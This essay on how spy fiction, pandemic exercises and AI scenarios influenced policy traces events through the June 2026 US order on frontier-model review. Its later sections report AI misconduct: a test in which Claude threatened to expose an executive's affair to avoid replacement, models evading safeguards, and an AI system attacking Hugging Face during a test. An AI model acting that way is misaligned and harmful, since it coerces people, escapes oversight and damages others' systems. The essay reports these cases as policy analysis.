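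A month later, on 30 March 1909, a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence met in secret to consider foreign espionage. The first witness, according to The Independent's *Early secret agents*, was Colonel James Edmonds, whose job at the War Office was to uncover foreign spies. Edmonds, who had once advised Roberts, admitted that neither the police nor the Post Office had ever reported a case to the War Office. He had no direct evidence that Germany intended to sabotage anything, and said "one can only assume their intentions". He still described an extensive spy organisation much like the one in Le Queux's book.

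The subcommittee asked for a list of known cases before its next meeting, in April. The War Office had very few, so Edmonds added reports that readers had sent to Le Queux. One informant, whom the official file describes as "a well-known novelist", reported almost hitting a cyclist while driving down a quiet lane near Portsmouth. The cyclist had a map, was taking notes and cursed in German. Edmonds's granddaughter, Judy Marshall, later described another source in a letter to the *Independent*. She wrote that the naval writer F. T. Jane had kidnapped a German from Portsmouth and left him in the Duke of Bedford's animal park, and that the publicity produced dozens of letters about suspicious Germans.

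The number of such reports depends on how many people are looking for spies. Suppose a million people read a spy story, one in a hundred then notices a foreigner with a map, and one in a hundred of those writes to the War Office. It would receive 100 letters even if there were no spies in the country.

Duns says in *The Spies We've Loved* that a last-minute document persuaded the subcommittee. A German had supposedly taken a French commercial traveller's bag off a train by mistake, and the Frenchman had found invasion plans in the similar bag left behind. But the war secretary, Richard Haldane, who chaired the subcommittee, had already said at its first meeting that it was "quite clear" Germans were doing a great deal of reconnaissance in Britain. Less than a year earlier, he had told Parliament that there was no evidence of a large spy network. The Home Office and the Post Office urged moderation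 in July, probably too late to matter.

Morrison thinks Haldane changed position because of the public mood. In a 1909 letter to the former prime minister Arthur Balfour, Haldane called the stories of German plans reaching the War Office "almost always ridiculous". But he worried that nervous voters would not let the army go overseas when it was needed, and that treating Germany as the enemy made it harder to improve relations. Critics now make that last complaint about AI stories and China. The letter is mainly about invasion plans, though, so Haldane may sincerely have believed that some Germans were gathering information.

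Historians later found from German intelligence records that Le Queux's spy army was imaginary. Between 1903 and 1906 a few Germans living in Britain reported on French shipping, but were reluctant to continue once Britain became the likely enemy.

Historians generally agree that the fiction mattered. *In Service of Empire* (2010), an article in the CIA's journal, says certain spy novels "carried huge weight" in British defence councils. Routledge's description of a modern edition of *Spies of the Kaiser* credits the book with a major part in creating MI5, the domestic security service. Cambridge University Library's *Spy Fever* also mentions officials' ignorance of what Germany was planning. The documentary evidence linking fiction to policy is stronger here than for *WarGames* or *Contagion*, because the committee's own file contains material that came through the novelist.

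### Was the Secret Service Bureau needed anyway?

The Secret Service Bureau, from which MI5 and the foreign intelligence service MI6 developed, began work in October 1909. It started with two officers, according to Andrew's authorised history of MI5, so it was a cheap precaution. Its defenders can argue that Britain needed such a service whether or not Le Queux was right, because without one the government could not check his claims. Germany also tried to organise its spying in Britain better from 1911. Most of its recruits were useless, but they did exist, and a court convicted one of them, Armgaard Graves, in July 1912.

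The Bureau's mistake was to try to catch the spies instead of finding out whether there were any. Vernon Kell, who ran its domestic side, counted three Germans among the most important cases of its first six months. Two had aroused suspicion by driving regularly to the coast, and the third by the way he held his carriage reins. William Klare was a German agent, though an unsuccessful one, and when the Bureau could find no evidence against him, it manufactured some. Someone in a Portsmouth barber's shop offered him a secret report on torpedoes, and police arrested him with it. The dockyard police received £20 for their help, and the barber received £30.

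The law that followed is harder to defend. In 1909 Edmonds had given the subcommittee a draft bill to strengthen the Official Secrets Act, and in 1911 Parliament passed a new Act without debate. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that a suspect had done anything in particular to harm the state. They could rely on the suspect's conduct or "known character". Kell had asked for this change in his reports because the Bureau could not prove its suspicions in court. But the Bureau may have lacked proof because many of the suspects were innocent, and that possibility should have counted against the change.

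The committee had an early reason to doubt its evidence, because much of it came from people who had just read a description of what to look for. It could have asked how many such reports to expect if there were no spies, and sent a detective to investigate a sample. Before the smallpox vaccination campaign, American hospital managers asked for evidence of the threat and received none. If a government can't get an answer quickly, it can pay for a small investigation and wait for the results before giving anyone new powers.

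### Event 201 and the monkeypox exercise

On 18 October 2019, fifteen people from business, government and public health met at a New York hotel to discuss a fictional pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* lists the World Economic Forum and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the centre's co-hosts. The players included George Gao, who led China's disease control centre, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA. About 130 guests watched, and anyone could follow online. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passed from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and spread around the world, killing 65 million people.

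When a real coronavirus appeared in China, people asked the organisers whether they had predicted it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied on 24 January, in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), that it had made no prediction and had said so at the time of the exercise. It added that its figures for the fictional virus did not resemble those for the real one.

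Others then claimed that the organisers had known about the outbreak. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, said so in a December 2021 interview. Science Feedback's *Event 201 isn’t evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) answered that a coronavirus was an obvious choice for an exercise, because another one had killed 774 people in the 2003 SARS outbreak. Crane (2025), in testimony filed with the North Dakota legislature, went further and called Event 201 the culmination of war games by a "biosecurity cartel". The testimony doesn't show that any lawmakers acted on the theory.

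Event 201 was never secret, but Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* found that the *Telegraph* was apparently the only major British outlet to cover it at the time. Most people therefore first heard of the exercise after the pandemic had made it look suspicious.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, had a similar experience. On 17 March 2021, NTI and the Munich Security Conference held an online exercise with 19 current and former leaders and experts. In the scenario, an engineered strain of monkeypox appeared in the fictional country of Brinia and killed 270 million people in 18 months. In May 2022, close to the scenario's start date, a real and far milder monkeypox outbreak spread through several countries. Logically Facts reports that a *New York Post* article about the "eerily" similar exercise circulated alongside claims that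 someone had planned the outbreak.

NTI replied on 24 May that its expert advisers had offered a range of diseases, and that it had wanted one unlike Covid so that players would think about new problems (HKBU Fact Check, 2022). Monkeypox was already a known risk, with an outbreak in Nigeria since 2017. NTI's exercises in the two previous years had used plague and flu.

Such coincidences are less surprising than they look. If organisers around the world published ten outbreak exercises a year, and each had a 5 per cent chance of resembling a real outbreak soon afterwards, the chance of at least one match would be about 40 per cent in a year and over 90 per cent in five years. Organisers also choose diseases that specialists consider likely, which makes a match more probable. The exercises that match nothing, such as the one about plague, attract no attention.

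Researchers have measured belief that the pandemic was planned, but not how much of that belief came from exercises. *The Paradox of Conspiracy Theory* cites a survey in which 71 per cent of Americans had heard the theory that someone planned the Covid outbreak. About a third of those, or roughly one American in four, thought it might be true. *Looking for Ties with Secret Agendas During the Pandemic* found that people inclined to believe in conspiracies had less trust in political, medical and scientific institutions, though not in medical staff. This is an association, and distrust may have led people to the theories rather than the reverse. The effect on behaviour is also unclear, since *The Paradox of Conspiracy Theory* reports that such beliefs had a positive effect on precautions and on intentions to get vaccinated.

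### What a label can do

Organisers now label their scenarios more prominently. Like the pages for Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm, the Event 201 page now describes the modelling inputs as fictional, in a notice at the top that also calls the exercise a training resource. NTI added a notice about the real outbreak to its exercise report's page, with a link to questions and answers. The Public Health Communications Collaborative recommends answering rumours before they spread, for example by explaining that "Disease X" is a name for a possible future disease, not an existing virus.

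Labelling a scenario as fictional is unlikely to persuade anyone who already suspects the organisation that wrote it. In 2017 the Johns Hopkins centre published an 89-page scenario about a fictional coronavirus called SPARS. People later used it as proof that Covid was a plot, even though, as Gigafact's *Does a fictional pandemic exercise scenario conducted at Johns Hopkins* (2021) points out, page 6 calls the scenario hypothetical. The scenario's title dates the pandemic to 2025–2028, so people could also use it to claim that another pandemic was planned. In January 2024, Science Feedback reports, an Instagram video cited the document as evidence that "they already have the pandemic planned".

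Labels can still help journalists and undecided readers. A screenshot of page 40 doesn't include a disclaimer from page 6, so the label should appear on every page and throughout any video. Before an exercise, organisers could also publish their reasons for choosing a disease, because an explanation written after an outbreak looks like an excuse. They could number the years in the story (Year 1, Year 2) instead of using calendar years, unless the date is part of a forecast.

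An early sign of trouble is when someone first asks whether the exercise predicted real events. Organisers who have prepared an answer can give it that day. They should take the question seriously, because some mistrust of health authorities comes from real abuses. Science Feedback's *Infectious disease outbreaks* (2026) gives the example of the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. It also reports that people still cite preparedness exercises as proof that outbreaks are planned, so even a prompt answer will not end the rumours.

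### When the disaster doesn't arrive

1910 passed without a German invasion, and the campaigners got their Official Secrets Act a year later. During the First World War, the home secretary pointed out that enemy spies had committed no sabotage. Le Queux answered that the time was not yet ripe. Authors can evidently keep their influence after a predicted date passes, especially when they treat the absence of the danger as part of the enemy's plan.

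The best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from American tornadoes, because about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared places with different false-alarm rates from 1986 onwards, allowing for how frequent and severe the tornadoes were and how much notice people had. They concluded that a higher recent local false-alarm rate significantly increased deaths and injuries, as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

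Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter or other precautions after a warning. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and compared the answers with five years of local records. Residents didn't know their county's rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

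The two results may be compatible. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, while Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing. The false-alarm rate in the survey also averaged about 87 per cent, and nearly a third of respondents lived where every warning had been false, so the survey included few places with accurate warnings for comparison. Other studies that Lim and colleagues review have mixed results. One, by Ripberger and colleagues, found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service, so a forecaster can't protect its reputation simply by issuing fewer warnings.

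It is uncertain how well this applies to catastrophe scenarios. A family may hear several tornado warnings in a year and learn within an hour whether each was right, while an official may read one AI scenario and wait years to find out. Sheltering for an hour is also a small burden compared with building a new stockpile or pausing AI development, so officials may be less forgiving of false alarms than families are.

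Even someone who estimates a disaster's probability correctly will often seem wrong. If a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 59 per cent chance that five years will pass without it. A government could still be right to prepare, even though the preparation will look like a waste in most years. A measure that costs $10 million a year and would prevent $500 million of damage when the disaster happens prevents an average of $50 million of damage a year.

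An author's credibility is at risk when officials repeat a scenario's date but forget its probability, as many did before *AI 2027* revised its forecasts. It helps to state at the start how likely the date is to pass without the disaster, and what evidence would show that the author had overestimated the danger. If the date does pass, the author should explain what happened before critics do. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that such openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust. Authors can also recommend measures that would be useful without the disaster, such as backup controls for a water system, so that officials who act on the warning can point to a benefit even if nothing happens.

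## AI scenarios and official action, 2017 to 2026

Film-makers and forecasters had been showing officials scenarios of AI catastrophe for years before 2026, but nobody has traced a law, order or budget to any of them. Then in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model that was so good at hacking that the company would let only selected organisations use it. Eight weeks later President Trump, who had returned to office promising to free AI companies from oversight, signed an order inviting them to show the government such models before release.

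### *Slaughterbots* and the Geneva talks

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film of about eight minutes, with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology. In the film, a salesman shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the person's skull. Unidentified attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students.

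Campaigners showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, while government experts were there for their first formal meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The campaigners could therefore propose a ban to people who were able to act on it. But countries had been discussing the subject since 2014 and had set up the expert group in 2016, so the film did not start the talks.

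The film did not bring an agreement either, and at the end of 2025, eight years later, there was still none. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. The members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a ban. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for a resolution on these weapons, but it led only to more consultations. The expert group had until a review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement.

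The United States already had rules on autonomous weapons when the film came out, in a directive the Pentagon issued in 2012. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, described the directive at a hearing in June 2025, transcribed in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Beall thought the country still had to decide what it wanted from any wider rules. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the directive, criticised the film within weeks of its release. He objected that its story required governments to mass-produce the drones, fail to develop defences and let terrorists get hold of them. Russell and his colleagues replied that a ban would prevent mass production.

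### *Mission: Impossible* and the 2023 order

One weekend in 2023, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. When Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

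The evidence that Biden saw the film is strong, since Reed was in the room and spoke about it within months. But Reed's remark suggests that Biden was already concerned about AI before he saw it, and the dates support this. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced that it was already developing an order. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers also discussed AI at several meetings that year.

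The order does not match the film closely. It required companies training the largest models to share certain safety test results with the government (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*), but any worry about powerful AI could have prompted that. Reed also recalled Biden seeing fake AI pictures of himself and his dog, and hearing how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. These demonstrations match the order's provisions on labelling AI-made content more closely than the film matches any part of the order.

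Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. His administration kept the AI Safety Institute that Biden had created but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When the White House wanted people who knew how to test advanced models in 2026, CAISI still had them.

### What officials did with *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read a detailed AI scenario. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). In May, Douthat (2025) interviewed the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. When Douthat interviewed Vance a few days later, Vance told him, "I actually read the paper of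 the guy that you had on."

Douthat then asked whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance replied. He worried that China would not pause, and that Americans would then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The interview confirms that he read it, but the administration's policy did not change direction afterwards. In July 2025 it published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for removing unnecessary regulation. It also urged Congress to stop states from making their own AI laws. Congress removed the proposal from two bills, and Trump then signed an order to deter such laws with lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to AIP, a physics organisation that reports on science policy. Vance was a go-between for advisers who wanted the ban and Trump supporters who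 opposed it. In March 2026 the White House proposed a legislative framework that would largely leave AI companies alone, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026).

Members of Congress were using AI stories by then, though not necessarily *AI 2027*. At the June 2025 hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a machine army. He said he was working on a bill to require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked where the red line was. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI can build its own successors, which is also the turning point in *AI 2027*.

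Nobody at the hearing named *AI 2027*. The idea of AI improving itself is much older than the scenario, and others were also giving similar dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that his company expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. An official who talks about self-improving AI in 2027 may therefore not have read the scenario.

The committee spent more time on a demonstration in which Anthropic put its Claude model to work in a fictional company. The company's emails showed the model that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies publish such research. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. That day the committee's leaders introduced a bill on a different subject,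 which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI.

### Does a story about a race encourage one?

In *AI 2027*, a Chinese company is two months behind an American one, and critics think this makes slowing down look like surrender. A guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a podcast episode about American and Chinese AI policy, said that *AI 2027* and an earlier essay, *Situational Awareness*, "hyperstition the race", meaning they help bring about the race they describe. *AI 2027* expresses the hope that its scenario will not come true, but Vance's answer to Douthat follows the logic of its plot.

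Defenders reply that American officials had seen new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade. At the June hearing, members compared AI to the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, comparisons that did not come from the scenario. Given this, the defenders consider it an achievement that a vice president treated a pause as an open question.

The interview is weak evidence for either side. Douthat brought up the pause, and a vice president who had not read *AI 2027* could easily have mentioned China in reply. A similar answer from before he read it would help show whether the scenario influenced him, but none has been found. The scenario probably did little to create the race, which was already official policy. It is also hard to argue that the scenario made it possible to discuss a slowdown inside the government, since no proposal for one followed.

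The American and Chinese governments did consider official talks on AI risks before a summit in May 2026, but that was after Anthropic's announcement. *Plan A*, written later by the same team as the scenario, centres on cooperation between the two countries.

### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. At first only about 50 companies got access, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

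The administration already knew such models were coming. About a week earlier, Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pressed the heads of the leading AI companies about security and possible cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report relayed by Awesome Capital's *Axios* (2026). A *Wall Street Journal* article, reposted as SarkariForms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, probably describes the same call. Vance, alarmed partly by a White House briefing on the latest models, told the executives that attacks could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and said, "We all need to work together on this."

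Officials moved quickly over the next month:

- Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest banks.
- The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access.
- On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test models before release.
- On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order under which companies would release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

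*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable on 16 April at which the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". One of the experts, Robert Atkinson, doubted that AI would kill anyone but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

### The abandoned signing

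The White House invited the heads of AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks, who had recently left his job as the White House's AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down.

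Accounts differ on who else was responsible for the delay. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also helped persuade the White House, with support from officials including some of Vance's staff. Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay, according to PYMNTS. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several chief executives couldn't attend. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), one source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

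The draft proposed a voluntary review, so it would not have slowed anyone who chose not to take part. It already ruled out compulsory licences. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated support for the review.

### What the June order does

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June without a ceremony. It sets up a three-step review. The NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government also choose those partners together. A separate section creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

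The main change from the May draft was to cut the length of access from 90 days to 30. Neil Chilson, a critic of heavy AI regulation, had pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six went through a 90-day review, the testers would be testing about six models at any time. With 30-day reviews, they would be testing about two, but would have only a third as long to find problems in each.

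Commentators disagreed about how much the order mattered. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) called it a fundamental change. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argued that it might make no practical difference, because most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. Both can be right, because the administration had changed its stated position and made a formal decision, but that decision mostly extended existing practice to more agencies.

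Implementation is harder to judge. Agencies had until 1 August to design the review. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the White House gave a few companies an outline in August but had not published the details by early September. More than two dozen advocates asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them. Until they are public, outsiders can't check whether a review has ever delayed or changed a release.

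### Why a demonstration worked better

The link between Mythos and the order is better documented than any link between an AI story and a policy. Hassett named the model while the White House was working on the order, saying that "Mythos is the first" of its kind. The order doesn't mention Mythos, but it provides for tests of the ability that made Mythos alarming. An explainer on the order by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) also describes the risk as AI that finds unknown flaws and carries out complex attacks with little human help.

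The order had other causes besides Mythos. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, officials had been working on a testing framework before Mythos. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, also points to evidence of models getting around their safeguards and to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. That quarrel better explains a separate memorandum of 6 June, which lets the government drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. Voters were suspicious of AI, and more than 60 Trump supporters, led by Steve Bannon, had asked for compulsory testing. But some of these pressures already existed in March, when the White House was still proposing to leave the companies alone. Mythos probably determined both the order's timing and its focus on hacking.

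Officials could test the danger from Mythos themselves. The NSA used it to look for flaws in Microsoft products, much as the agency's own team had broken into Pentagon computers during the Eligible Receiver exercise in 1997. No agency could test whether the AI in *AI 2027* would deceive its makers, because that AI was hypothetical.

The danger also fell within the existing duties of particular departments, which could act on it. Bessent was responsible for the financial system, and banks could repair their software. CAISI could test the next model. Even Sacks, who denied that Mythos was an existential threat, wanted everyone to use AI to strengthen their security. None of this required the United States to slow down, a step that a reader who accepted the argument of *AI 2027* would have had to consider.

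Anthropic may have helped to convince officials by restricting the model and so giving up sales, although it also gained a great deal of publicity.

But the Mythos demonstration persuaded officials only of the danger from hacking, not of the main concern of *AI 2027*, which is losing control of AI. The tests in the order measure hacking ability, so a model that concealed its aims but was a poor hacker would not qualify for review. Goldman notes that the administration framed the issue as one of national security and said little about existential danger.

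Officials may have learned from earlier scenarios how to interpret Mythos. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, was describing an imagined disaster when he warned about water plants, since nobody had used the model to attack one. Advocates who worried about such futures had already worked out what a government might do, and many of the ideas under discussion in May 2026 came from Biden's order.

There is little evidence for this reading in Vance's case. He hasn't credited *AI 2027* with his alarm, and a briefing on real models explains it better. Bessent was among the officials pushing hardest for the order, and there is no record that he read the scenario. Officials had been rehearsing cyberattacks on power and telephone systems since the 1990s. If they had been following *AI 2027*, they would probably have said more about losing control of AI. The reading is stronger for institutions and proposals,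 because CAISI and the precedent of Biden's order were already available, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

Earlier warnings may also have made the order harder to pass. Opponents could describe a voluntary cybersecurity measure as something for "doomers" because people already associated AI safety with predictions of extinction. It is unclear whether the label affected Trump, who, according to the same source, "just hates regulation".

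### The September warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Current employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with this warning, which did not describe a scenario.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had introduced with Moran that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed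 a select committee solely on AI.

Leaders did much less. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. The Senate was more active. LaCasse cites a report that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a safety bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, mainly because of Coxon's resignation. Congress enacted no AI safety law before the election.

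A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". The same lawmaker supported a select committee because it could learn about AI and "do that work for me". The lawmaker rejected the prediction but still backed a step that many of the people alarmed by it wanted, though it was the least demanding one on offer.

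Coxon's warning followed a real incident in July, when an AI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was already preparing an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Under Birkland's theory, that attack, which had a known victim, would explain much of September's activity. Most likely the attack made members more willing to listen, and the resignation gave them a reason to speak that week.

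The June order was easier to enact than the September proposals, so the different outcomes do not show that demonstrations lead to decisions and warnings lead only to talk. Trump could sign an order once his advisers agreed or eased their objections, while Congress needed majorities in both houses during an election campaign. Some of the September proposals also asked for far more than the June order had. California passed laws on independent safety assessments and AI auditors around this time, but it had been working on them long before Coxon resigned.

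### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They had been preparing a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. Hakeem Jeffries, their House leader, was reportedly open to it in September but undecided, and some Democrats on existing committees feared losing influence. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

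Congress has several proposals ready. Besides the September bills, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put one forward in June. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* judged it the strongest so far but doubted its chances. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed another. Future of Life Institute reported in the spring that Trump had expressed some support for a kill switch. Any bill still needs his signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

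Candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots rather than on extinction, and AI seems to have decided few contests in the election outside some local races. The new majority has a political reason to legislate on those campaign issues, but not necessarily on the dangers that scenario writers worry about most.

| Episode | Level reached | Strength of the evidence |
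|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | Attention from diplomats; no treaty by the end of 2025 | Strong that officials saw it; weak that it changed the talks |
| *Mission: Impossible*, 2023 | A formal decision followed, which Trump revoked in 2025 | Strong that Biden saw it; weak that it affected the order |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Attention | Strong that Vance read it; no decision traced to it |
| Claude's blackmail test, 2025 | Attention in Congress | Strong, from the hearing transcript; no law traced to it |
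| Mythos, 2026 | Formal decision, with implementation begun but mostly hidden | Strong that it prompted the order; weak that scenarios shaped officials' reaction |
| Anthropic insiders' warnings, 2026 | Stated positions and proposed bills | Fairly strong for the burst of activity, though the July cyberattack also contributed |
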